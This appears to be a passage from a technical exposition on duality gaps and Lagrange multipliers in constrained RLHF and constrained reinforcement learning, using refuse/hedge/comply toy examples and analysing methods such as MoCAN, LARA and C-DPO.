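
| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 4 | 0.5 |
| Comply | 10 | 1 |

Here the limit, d = 0.5, is a tolerated level of harm, not the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The best policy within the limit is to hedge, so v(0.5) = 4.

With weight λ, hedging scores 4 − 0.5λ and complying scores 10 − λ. Hedging beats complying only if λ exceeds 12, and it beats refusing only if λ is below 8. No λ meets both conditions, so hedging is unsupported.

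| λ | Refuse | Hedge | Comply | Bound g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 6 |

The bound is the highest score in the row plus 0.5λ. It is lowest at λ = 10, where it equals 5, so the duality gap is 1. On the graph, the line from refusing to complying has a height of 5 at a cost of 0.5, and hedging lies one unit below it.

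The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Moving from refusing to hedging adds 8 units of reward per unit of cost, while moving from hedging to complying adds 12, so any λ low enough to make the first move worthwhile makes the second worthwhile too. If hedging had a reward of 5 or more, the second move would no longer add more reward per unit of cost than the first, and some λ would make hedging optimal.

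The gap also makes λ unreliable as a shadow price. In this example, the value function is 0 for limits below 0.5, 4 for limits from 0.5 to just below 1, and 10 for limits of 1 or more. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore gains nothing, although a shadow price of 10 would suggest a gain of 1. Boyd and Vandenberghe assume that there is no gap when they derive the shadow-price interpretation.

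Adapting λ doesn't help. If the plain update rule starts at λ = 9.9 with a step size of 0.4, the best response is to comply, which exceeds the limit by 0.5, so λ rises to 10.1. The best response is then to refuse, which leaves slack of 0.5, so λ falls back to 9.9. Training alternates between these two policies forever and never produces one that hedges, although the average cost over many iterations is exactly 0.5.

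*A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, a letter to the journal that had published Everett's paper, objects to this kind of result. It gives examples in which each penalised problem is easy to solve, but there is no apparent way to combine the solutions into a reasonable approximation of the desired one. The objection does not refute Everett's theorem, since refusing is the true solution for a limit of 0 and complying for a limit of 1, but the theorem does not supply a solution for a limit of 0.5.

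### Closing the gap with a coin flip

Suppose the model may also choose at random. If it refuses with probability one-half and complies otherwise, its average reward is 5 and its average cost is 0.5. This policy meets the limit and beats hedging. The constrained value rises to 5, the best bound stays at 5, and the gap is gone. Random choice fills in the dent, because the mixtures of two policies lie on the straight line between their points. (The zero-gap theorems for unrestricted policies generalise this observation.)

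Does such a lottery meet the intent of a "hard" constraint? For resource allocation, Brooks and Geoffrion write that if mixed strategies are acceptable, the problem "should have been written" with them from the start. On this view, the gap came from an artificial ban on randomness. This is reasonable for harms that add up, such as small errors that a support team later corrects. If a company can tolerate 500 units of such harm per thousand conversations, it has no reason to care how they are distributed.

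It is much less reasonable when one full answer is enough to do the damage. A user who asks five times has a 31/32 chance, or about 97%, of getting at least one full answer. The average cost per response is still 0.5, but the limit no longer protects anyone against a persistent user. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, defend constraints partly because a stated level is a claim about the model that others can check. The coin flip passes that check if the claim is about the average, but half its responses fail if the claim is about each response.

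Banning randomness wouldn't fix the average constraint either. Suppose n equally common prompts all offer the same three responses. With an even n, a deterministic policy can refuse half of the prompts and comply with the rest, for an average reward of 5. With an odd n, it hedges on one prompt and divides the others equally, for an average of 5 − 1/n. The gap is 1 with one prompt but less than 0.01 with 101. Which prompt arrives now determines the response, as the coin flip did before. Everett recommended multipliers especially for dividing limited resources among independent activities. Prompts that share one allowance of harm fit this description if the model can choose its response to each prompt independently. An objection to the coin flip is therefore an objection to limiting the average, whether or not the model is random.

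If the limit of 0.5 is meant for every response, we can again use the repair from the last section, which charges λ only for responses whose cost is above 0.5. Refusing then scores 0, hedging 4 and complying 10 − λ, so any λ above 6 selects hedging. The best bound is 4, the same as the constrained value. Boyd and Vandenberghe warn that equivalent formulations of a problem can have very different duals. For these three deterministic policies, "average cost at most 0.5" and "never a response with cost above 0.5" allow exactly the same choices, but only the average-cost constraint has a duality gap, which is 1.

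### Planes for several limits

With m costs, each policy is a point in m + 1 dimensions, with coordinates C₁, …, C_m and J. The line becomes a plane that rises by λ_i per unit of cost i. Every term λ_i(d_i − C_i) is non-negative for a policy within all the limits, so the two-line proof carries over:

$$v(d_1,\dots,d_m)\;\le\;\min_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big[J(\pi)+\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,(d_i-C_i(\pi))\Big].$$

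The gap is again the height of the hull above the value function if some allowed policy stays strictly within every limit.

In one example, a user asks for information about a named person. The model can refuse, hedge, quote private records or make up plausible details, and the limit is 0.25 for each kind of harm.

| Policy | Reward | Privacy cost | Misinformation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
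| Hedge | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quote records | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Make up details | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Hedging is the best deterministic policy within both limits. It beats refusing only if λ₁ + λ₂ is below 16, and it beats both full answers only if the sum is above 24, so no pair of weights makes it optimal for the penalized objective. Having a second weight to tune therefore doesn't help the developer. The best bound is 5, at weights of 10 and 10. A lottery that refuses half the time and gives each full answer a quarter of the time attains this bound.

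Brooks and Geoffrion showed how to compute such bounds. Given policies π₁, …, π_N with known scores, choose probabilities p_t that solve the linear program

$$\max_{p\ge 0}\;\sum_{t} p_t\,J(\pi_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t p_t\,C_i(\pi_t)\le d_i \;\text{ for each } i,\qquad \sum_t p_t=1.$$

The value of the linear program over lotteries is the height of the convex hull, and its optimal dual variables are the best multipliers. With m limits, some optimal lottery mixes at most m + 1 policies, so two were enough for one limit and three for two.

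When there are too many policies to list, the method starts by solving the program for a few of them. It then uses the resulting Lagrange multipliers as penalty weights, finds the policy that maximises the penalised objective, and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until the new policy doesn't improve on the program's current solution. With finitely many policies this takes finitely many steps, although in RLHF each step would be a full training run.

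The output is the best lottery, which may include none of the policies the developer wanted. Brooks and Geoffrion expected some policies in the lottery to be good approximate solutions if the achievable points lie densely near the boundary of their hull. In the first example the points are not dense there, and the two policies in the lottery have costs of 0 and 1. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* reached a similar conclusion for problems made up of yes-or-no decisions, where multipliers can produce an optimal solution if and only if it is an extreme point (corner) of the relevant convex set.

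### A gap along a smooth curve

Gaps do not require a handful of isolated policies. Ramirez and colleagues adapt a continuous example from two blog posts by Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova:

$$\min_{0\le x\le \pi/2}\;\cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sin x\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

Here cos x is a loss to minimise and sin x is the cost. As x increases, the loss falls and the cost rises, so the best choice is the largest allowed x, x* = arcsin ε, which gives a loss of √(1−ε²).

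A penalty weight λ ≥ 0 replaces the constraint with the objective P(x) = cos x + λ sin x. Its second derivative is

$$P''(x) = -\cos x-\lambda\sin x,$$

which is negative for every x from 0 up to, but not including, π/2. P is therefore strictly concave, and a strictly concave function on an interval takes its minimum only at an end. The values there are P(0) = 1 and P(π/2) = λ. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the cost is 1 and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the cost is zero and the loss is as high as it can be. At λ = 1 the two ends tie. No weight gives x*.

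Since this is a minimisation, the dual function gives lower bounds:

$$\min_x\big[\cos x+\lambda(\sin x-\varepsilon)\big]=\min(1,\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon.$$

This is highest at λ = 1, where it equals 1 − ε. The duality gap is then

$$\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}-(1-\varepsilon).$$

At ε = 0.6 the constrained loss is 0.8 and the best bound is 0.4, so the gap is 0.4. The gap is largest at ε = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, where it is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. The achievable points form a quarter of a circle. Minimizing a weighted sum reaches only the two ends of this arc, and the gap is the vertical distance from the arc to the straight line between them.

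The first-order condition, that the derivative of P is zero at x*, gives λ = ε/√(1−ε²), which is 0.75 at ε = 0.6. Because P is strictly concave, this weight gives x*, the desired answer, the highest penalised loss of any point. Its penalised loss is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25, compared with 1 at one end and 0.75 at the other.

Ramirez and colleagues reached x* with an adapted multiplier at every limit they tried from 0.1 to 0.8, but only with strongly damped updates. Their method converges to x* even though x* does not minimise the penalised loss. The rule that an adapted multiplier, once settled, can achieve no more than a fixed one does not apply here, because it assumes that training finds the optimum for that multiplier.

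### Recognising a dent in practice

*Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) compares the weighted sum to a tilted plane on which a pebble rolls downhill, with the weight setting the tilt. On a convex trade-off curve, a small change in tilt moves the pebble's resting place slightly. On a concave curve, the pebble ends up at one of two corners, and changing the tilt affects only how many starting points lead to each. Real curves probably mix both shapes, so a slight change in weight can send training from one convex stretch to another.

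Ramirez and colleagues give two illustrations that use the same losses and optimiser and differ only in the model. They show that a loss that is convex in the model's outputs doesn't guarantee a convex trade-off curve when the variables are a network's weights. Ramirez and colleagues consider it hopeless to prove convexity for a large network, and add that checking the curve near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

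A failed search for a weight is only weak evidence of a gap. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights from 0 to 100. The average probability was 54% at a weight of 1 and 75% at the next weight, 2.15, and no weight on the grid came within a percentage point of 70%. The grid was probably too coarse, though a dent in the achievable set could also produce such a jump. When they adapted the multiplier instead, it settled at about 1.83 with the probability at 70%, and they concede that a finer sweep might find a suitable fixed weight. In another experiment, they limited the share of active weights in a small network to 50%. Five tedious steps of bisection between two initial guesses found a penalty that gave 50.5%, so this search gives no sign of a gap.

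### A gap, a tie and a multiplier out of reach

Penalised training can go wrong in ways that need different remedies, even when a developer has the best possible λ or a sequence of weights that approaches the best bound.

With only deterministic policies, the refuse–hedge–comply example has a gap in value even though a best multiplier exists (λ = 10). A best multiplier exists whenever some allowed policy π₀ has a cost strictly below the limit d. In that case g(λ) is at least J(π₀) + λ(d − C(π₀)), which grows without bound as λ rises, so g reaches its minimum at a finite λ. Strict feasibility alone therefore guarantees a best multiplier but not a zero gap.

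If the model may also randomise, the gap closes, but maximising the penalised score still doesn't identify the constrained optimum. At λ = 10, always refusing, always complying and every mixture of the two, including the coin flip, maximise the penalised score, though their costs range from 0 to 1. A training program can therefore solve the penalised problem correctly and still return a policy that violates the limit. When policies are unrestricted, a KL term breaks such ties because the tilted reference policy is then the only maximiser.

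The last failure occurs when no finite multiplier attains the dual optimum. The penalty on unsafe responses in the previous section was one example, but a simpler one shows the geometry. Suppose a policy reveals a fraction t of a sensitive answer, for a reward of t and a cost of t², and the cost limit is zero. Only t = 0 is allowed, so the constrained value is 0 and strict feasibility fails here too. For λ ≥ 1/2, the penalised optimum is t = 1/(2λ) and the bound is 1/(4λ). The bound approaches 0 as λ grows, so there is no gap, but it is positive for every finite λ. At λ = 50 the model still reveals 1% of the answer. The value function is √d, which rises vertically at d = 0, so a line touching it there would need an infinite slope.

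| Example | Best bound and constrained value | Best multiplier | Does a weighted sum select the constrained optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, hedge or comply, deterministic | 5 and 4 | 10 | Never |
| Refuse, hedge or comply, with lotteries | 5 and 5 | 10 | Only in a tie with other policies |
| Partial answer with a limit of zero | 0 and 0 | None is finite | Only as λ goes to infinity |

A training log does not fully distinguish these cases. In the third, λ keeps growing while the measured violation shrinks towards zero. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no model can satisfy the constraint, but if that were so, the violation would level off above zero. The other two cases can produce the same log, with λ hovering around 10 while the policy jumps between refusing and complying. They differ in whether the developer would accept a model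 that chooses at random between the two.

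## Why the gap vanishes when any random policy is allowed

All the gaps in the last section came from sets of policies that left out lotteries. Most papers on constrained RLHF instead let π be any probability distribution over responses, limit only average costs and keep the KL term in the objective. Under those conditions the duality gap is zero, and the proof is short. This result is the best argument against blaming duality gaps when penalised training goes wrong. Huang and colleagues, Chittepu and colleagues, and Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*) all build their methods on it.

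### The proof

Written out, the average cost of a policy is

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,c(x,y)\Big].$$

The average cost and the average reward are both linear in π, because each is a sum of π's probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers.

The KL divergence is nonlinear but convex in π, so the objective J, which subtracts β times the divergence, is concave. A response with probability p under π and q under π_ref contributes p log(p/q) to the divergence, and the second derivative of this expression with respect to p is 1/p, which is positive. Liu and colleagues calculate the full matrix of second derivatives of J, which has −β/p for each response on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

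Now take two policies π₁ and π₂ and a number t between 0 and 1. The mixture π_t = tπ₁ + (1−t)π₂ is again a policy: for each prompt, the model uses π₁ with probability t and π₂ otherwise. Its cost and objective are

$$C(\pi_t)=t\,C(\pi_1)+(1-t)\,C(\pi_2),$$

$$J(\pi_t)=t\,J(\pi_1)+(1-t)\,J(\pi_2)+\beta\big[\,t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_t)+(1-t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_t)\,\big],$$

where the divergences are averages over prompts. The bracket is never negative, so a mixture does at least as well as the straight line between its two ingredients.

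It follows that the value function v is concave. If π₁ is the best policy within a limit d₁ and π₂ the best within d₂, their mixture stays within td₁ + (1−t)d₂, and so

$$v\big(td_1+(1-t)d_2\big)\;\ge\;t\,v(d_1)+(1-t)\,v(d_2).$$

The achievable set may still have an irregular lower edge, but its upper boundary has no dent.

The last ingredient is strict feasibility, a policy whose average cost is below the developer's limit d and whose objective is finite. It means that v is defined on both sides of d. A concave function has a supporting line at any such point, a line that touches the function there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call its slope λ. This slope is finite, and it isn't negative because v never falls as the limit rises. For any policy π, the line at cost C(π) gives

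$$J(\pi)\;\le\;v\big(C(\pi)\big)\;\le\;v(d)+\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives J(π) + λ(d − C(π)) ≤ v(d) for every policy, which means g(λ) ≤ v(d). Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so g(λ) = v(d) and the gap is zero. With m limits, the line becomes a plane with slopes λ₁, …, λ_m, and the rest of the argument is the same.

### What each premise does

Strict feasibility is usually easy to satisfy. In the three-response example with costs of −2, −1 and +1, always refusing has an average cost of −2, so every limit above −2 qualifies. The strictly feasible policy must have a finite KL divergence, however, so it may only use responses that the reference policy can give. With several limits, one policy needs room under all of them at once. Liu and colleagues argue that developers often know of such a policy in advance. (Their printed condition allows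 a policy slightly above the limit, which looks like a sign error, since the proof needs one below it.)

Each premise can fail, and the consequences differ.

| Premise | Its use in the proof | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and costs are averages over responses | A mixture's cost is the average of its ingredients' costs | A limit on the variance of cost, or a condition on the averages within each long output |
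| The KL divergence is convex | Mixing never lowers the objective below the straight line | With β = 0 the objective is linear: still no gap, but ties appear |
| Every mixture is an allowed policy | The value function is concave | Deterministic policies, or a network that cannot represent the mixture |
| Strict feasibility | The supporting line has a finite slope | A limit of zero on the probability of an unsafe response |

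It matters that the constraint is on average cost, because a mixture of two policies that each satisfy a limit on variance can violate that limit. Suppose one policy always incurs a cost of 0 and another always incurs a cost of 1. Neither has any variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 1/4, which violates any limit below 1/4.

The per-response constraint is missing from the table because no premise fails when a developer relaxes it to an average.

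### From the right weight to the right policy

A zero gap means that the best bound equals the value of the constrained optimum. A developer also needs maximising the penalised score with the best λ to return the optimal policy.

Let π\* be the best policy within the limit and λ\* the best multiplier. Since π\* is within the limit,

$$J(\pi^*)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+\lambda^*\big(d-C(\pi^*)\big)\;\le\;g(\lambda^*)\;=\;J(\pi^*).$$

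Both inequalities are therefore equalities. The first equality means that λ\*(d − C(π\*)) = 0, so either the limit binds or the multiplier is zero. The second means that π\* maximises the penalised score at λ\*.

Without a KL term, more than one policy might maximise the same score. Adding the term makes the tilt in (4) the only maximiser, so π\* is the tilt at λ\*.

In the refuse–hedge–comply example, the rewards were 0, 4 and 10, the costs were 0, 0.5 and 1, and the cost limit was 0.5. Without a KL term, refusing, complying and every mixture of the two tied at the best penalty weight, λ = 10. Suppose the objective also has a KL term with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one-third. The tilted policy then gives refusing, hedging and complying weights proportional to 1, e^{4−λ/2} and e^{10−λ}. Its average cost is 0.5 exactly when the weights of refusing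 and complying are equal, which again happens at λ = 10. Now only one policy maximises the penalised score, and it refuses 42% of the time, hedges 16% and complies 42%. Its objective equals the bound g(10), at about 4.763. The KL penalty therefore determines which random policy the developer gets.

The best multiplier may not be unique even when the best policy is. For example, if a developer enters the same cost model twice under two names, only the sum λ₁ + λ₂ affects the policy. Huang and colleagues find that λ\* is unique exactly when no combination of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone. A combination that does has the same value for every response to a prompt, so no policy can change its average.

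### Finding the weight before training

The identity in the section on tilting gave the dual function for one prompt. With many prompts, the inner maximisation splits into a separate problem for each, and their values average out:

$$g(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i d_i+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big],\qquad Z_\lambda(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i(x,y)}{\beta}\Big). \tag{7}$$

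The trained policy does not appear in (7). Every expectation is over prompts or over responses from the reference policy, which the developer already has, so the developer can compute λ\* before training.

MoCAN, the version of the method of Huang and colleagues for developers who have reward and cost models, starts by sampling K responses to each prompt from the reference policy and scoring them. For a trial λ, it gives the k-th response to a prompt the weight

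$$w_k=\frac{\exp\big((r_k-\lambda c_k)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp\big((r_l-\lambda c_l)/\beta\big)}.$$

MoCAN estimates the tilted policy's expected cost, without training that policy, by taking the weighted average of the costs for each prompt and then averaging over prompts. It then adjusts λ by the plain update rule from the first section. MoCAN reweights the same stored responses at every step, whereas *Safe RLHF* needs new ones from a partly trained model.

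Once λ has settled at λ\*, MoCAN scores pairs of responses by r − λ\*c, draws a winner for each pair from the Bradley–Terry model and trains the language model on these artificial preferences with the DPO loss. With enough pairs and an unrestricted policy, the minimiser of this loss is the tilt at λ\*.

Liu and colleagues' method, C-DPO, uses the same dual function, but for every new λ it relabels the data, trains a model with DPO, measures that model's average cost and then adjusts λ. Huang and colleagues object to the amount of computation this takes and to the update, which can make λ negative.

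When λ is estimated from samples, the estimated cost is biased for small K because the weights involve a ratio of two sample averages. In tests by Huang and colleagues, λ stabilized with around 600 prompts for reasonably large safety margins, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt it tended to be too high, especially for strict limits. The small samples probably contained too few very safe responses, so only a heavier penalty could lower the estimated cost. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore worry more about too few responses per prompt than too few prompts.

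PeCAN, the second version, works from human preferences without separate reward or cost models. It first trains one model for helpfulness and one for each kind of safety, all by DPO from the same reference policy π_ref. For each trained model π_s, β log(π_s/π_ref) then recovers the corresponding score, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, as in the derivation of the tilt.

Such constants would make an absolute limit meaningless, but they cancel when the limit is a margin over the reference policy, since both policies answer the same prompts. The comparison also needs the reference policy's average safety score. Apart from the same constants, this score is minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the safety-trained model, and PeCAN estimates this divergence from the stored samples. If the preliminary models fit the preferences poorly, their log-ratios are poor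 scores and the error carries over to λ.

### One number for a frozen model

LARA, a method from Chittepu and colleagues, applies (7) without retraining the model. The average cost falls as λ rises, so LARA can find its single λ by bisection.

In the three-response example with a limit of 0, the average cost is about 0.80 at λ = 0 and −0.2 at λ = 1, so the right weight lies between them. The cost is too high at λ = 0.5, where it is 0.46, and at λ = 0.75, where it is 0.17. At λ = 0.875 it is −0.01, just within the limit. These three trials narrow the interval to 0.75–0.875, and the exact value is 0.868.

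Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To allow for differences between these prompts and later users' prompts, they repeated the calibration on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. The frozen model then generated 20 responses to each new prompt, and they kept the one with the highest r − λc. For a model based on Llama-3.2-3B, the values of λ were as follows.

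| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Out of reach |

The jump from 1.66 to 17.37 reflects strict feasibility running out. Near the lowest cost that the available responses allow, each further small reduction in cost requires giving up more reward, so the supporting line becomes steeper. This minimum depends partly on the sample. With 20 responses per prompt, no reweighting can bring the estimated cost below the average of the lowest sampled cost on each prompt, although an unrestricted policy could also use rarer, safer responses outside the sample.

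Chittepu and colleagues claim that λ has an exact interpretation for methods that choose among complete responses, such as this best-of-20 procedure. That seems slightly too strong, because the tilt draws responses at random with probabilities that depend on β, whereas best-of-20 always takes the highest-scoring response and moves from the reference policy by an amount that depends on the number of samples. They themselves warn against choosing among fewer responses than the calibration used. For methods that steer the model one token at a time, they call λ a heuristic, because the exact tilt would require a sum over all possible continuations after each token.

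They also prove that the estimated λ approaches the true one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the constants in the bound are very large. If rewards and penalised costs never exceed 1 in size and β = 1, the bound on the error from sampling responses is about 1,545 times the largest cost, divided by √K. Bringing it below a tenth of the largest cost would take more than 200 million responses per prompt, so only their experiments support their choice of 20.

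### When actions change what comes next

So far the model has chosen one complete response per prompt. An agent that talks with a user over many turns, or operates a computer, makes a sequence of choices, and each choice affects the situations it faces later. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that these sequential problems have no duality gap either.

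In this setting, an agent in state s takes action a with probability π(a | s), receives several rewards, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum of one reward while keeping those of the others above fixed levels. (A limit on cost fits this form if we treat the negative cost as a reward.) A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

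The earlier proof doesn't carry over directly, because the expected total is not concave in π. Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it chooses once more, and it earns a reward of 1 only by going left again. Always going left earns 1 and always going right earns 0. Averaging these two policies state by state gives an agent that goes left half the time at each choice. Its expected reward is 1/4, but concavity would require at least 1/2, the average of the two policies' rewards. Concavity fails here because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its choices, and a product need not be concave.

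Paternain and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing the variable. Instead of π, they work with the visit frequencies

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a),$$

which record how often the agent is in state s and takes action a. These are discounted frequencies, so early visits count for more than late ones. The expected total of a reward r_i is then

$$V_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}r_i(s,a)\,\rho(s,a),$$

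with integrals in place of sums when states and actions are continuous. Whatever the agent's dynamics, this is linear in ρ.

The set of possible visit frequencies is also convex. With finitely many states, ρ belongs to some policy exactly when it is non-negative and satisfies one balance equation for each state s′:

$$\sum_a\rho(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a).$$

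Here p₀ is the probability distribution over starting states. The equation requires the visits to s′ to match the arrivals there. If two sets of frequencies satisfy these linear equations, so does any mixture of them. For continuous states, Paternain and colleagues take the result from earlier work by Vivek Borkar.

A mixture of frequencies also corresponds to an ordinary policy. Its probability of taking an action in a state is the frequency of that action there divided by the total for the state. In the left–right example, an even mixture goes left at the first choice half the time. Only the always-left policy reaches the second choice, so the mixed policy always goes left there. It therefore earns 1/2, which is the average for the policies in the mixture.

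With ρ in place of π, the rest of the argument is the same as above. The value function is concave and strict feasibility gives it a supporting line of finite slope, so the gap is zero. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the problem is strictly feasible, and that any random policy is allowed. Because it has no KL term, it guarantees the value but not a unique policy, and finding the right policy among those that tie takes further work.

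For a language model that writes a single response, the sequential theorem adds little. If each token is an action and the text so far is the state, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Any distribution over complete responses therefore corresponds to a policy that chooses tokens one by one, so the first proof covers this case.

Paternain and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an agent that must cross a river on a grid. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent has to avoid with 99% probability. The gap between the bound and the constrained value effectively vanished when they computed the best path for each λ exactly. The gap shrank more slowly when they took only one policy-gradient step for each λ.

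Paternain and colleagues conclude that constrained and weighted problems trace the same Pareto front. They are right about which combinations of values the two can attain, but that does not make the two equally convenient. They acknowledge that the relation between a limit and its weight is not simple. On a straight stretch of the front, one weight corresponds to a range of limits.

### Averages, unrestricted policies and exact scores

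The theorem takes the average constraint as given, so it offers no protection against the unsafe responses that an average allows.

It also assumes that training can reach every policy. Liu and colleagues write their proof for π_θ, a network with weights θ, but they differentiate with respect to the probabilities of responses. Their calculation therefore shows that J is concave in those probabilities, but not whether it is concave in θ. J need not be concave in θ for the gap to be zero, because the gap depends only on which policies the network can produce, and it would be zero if the network could produce all of them. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, and it may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies that it can represent separately. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting gap for networks that approximate every policy closely, but they concede that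 most parametrisations in use are not that flexible.

Finally, strong duality concerns the scores that the developer supplies, whether or not they measure harm correctly. Huang and colleagues work out how much an inaccurate safety score can matter. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the score difference between two responses drawn from the reference policy. The true safety improvement then falls short of the required margin by at most

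$$\varepsilon\left(\sqrt{\tfrac12}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2\big]}\,\right),$$

where π̂ is the policy trained on the inaccurate scores. The second term grows as training moves away from the reference policy, because an error on a response that was rare at first matters more once the model gives that response often. If on every prompt training turns a response with a reference probability of 1% into the only response, the expectation is 100 and the factor multiplying ε is about 7.8. A larger KL coefficient limits this movement and with it the possible shortfall, at the price of a smaller gain in reward.

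## When the right weights do not single out the right policy

Even without a duality gap, maximising the penalised score at the best multipliers λ\* can return a policy that breaks the constraints. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which knowing λ\* does not help find the right policy.

### The monitoring problem

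An agent moves among three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. From either, it can stay or return to R₀. In the long run it must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, while spending as much time as possible in R₀. These constraints require minimum amounts of time instead of limiting cost, so each multiplier acts as a bonus.

The two floors leave at most a third of the time for R₀. An agent that chooses between its two available moves with a fair coin toss at every step spends a third of its time in each place, so this policy is optimal.

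The Lagrangian assigns a reward of 1 to each step in R₀, λ₁ to each step in R₁ and λ₂ to each step in R₂, and subtracts the constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3. The best policies for each range of weights are as follows.

| Weights | Best policies | Long-run share of time in R₀, R₁, R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1, λ₁ larger | Alternate between R₀ and R₁ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Both below 1, λ₂ larger | Alternate between R₀ and R₂ | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
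| Both below 1 and equal | Return to R₀ after every step elsewhere | 1/2, and the rest in any split |
| λ₁ above 1 and larger than λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | 0, 1, 0 |
| λ₂ above 1 and larger than λ₁ | Stay in R₂ | 0, 0, 1 |
| Both above 1 and equal | Settle in R₁ or R₂ | 0, and the rest in any split |
| One equal to 1, the other lower | Avoid the place with the lower weight | Any possible split between the other two |
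| Both equal to 1 | Every policy | Every possible split |

Only the last row contains the optimal policy, and it also has the best bound. Along the line λ₁ = λ₂ = λ, the bound is 1/2 − λ/6 up to λ = 1 and λ/3 beyond it, so its minimum is 1/3, at λ = 1. This equals the best possible share for R₀, so the gap is zero, as expected from the zero-gap theorem for sequential problems. But at these weights the agent earns 1 per step wherever it is, so never leaving R₁ scores as well as tossing the coin.

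Here the right policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, but every other policy ties with it. In the deterministic refuse–hedge–comply example, hedging maximised no weighted sum. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that no linear combination of the rewards can induce the desired policy. This is correct only if "induce" means "single out".

### Why ties are common

Write Π\* for the set of optimal policies under the constraints and Π(λ\*) for the set of policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the best multipliers. Proposition 1 of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is

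$$\Pi^*\subseteq\Pi(\lambda^*).$$

The proof is the chain of inequalities from the last section, which showed that π\* maximises the penalised score. Every constrained optimum is therefore in Π(λ\*), the set of policies that maximise the Lagrangian, but Π(λ\*) may also contain other policies. If the Lagrangian has a single maximiser, that policy must be the constrained optimum. If it has several, the developer still has to find one that satisfies the constraints. In the monitoring problem, Π(λ\*) contains every policy, so this search is the same as the original problem.

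Ties of this kind occur whenever the constraints make every optimal policy random. In the monitoring problem, for example, a deterministic agent always leaves R₀ by the same exit, so it ends up neglecting R₁ or R₂. Maximising the Lagrangian at λ\* is an unconstrained problem, and with finitely many states and actions such a problem always has a deterministic optimum, because the agent can take an action with the highest expected return in each state. The Lagrangian therefore has a deterministic maximiser that does not solve the constrained problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues infer that such cases are widespread, which seems right for problems without a KL or entropy term.

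### Right on average, wrong at every checkpoint

Suppose the agent follows the best policy for the current weights long enough to measure its shares of time. Each multiplier then rises by 0.3 times any shortfall from one-third, or falls by 0.3 times any excess. If the weights start at 0.92 and 0.96, training goes through the following cycle.

| Round | λ₁ | λ₂ | Time in R₀ | Time in R₁ | Time in R₂ |
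|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

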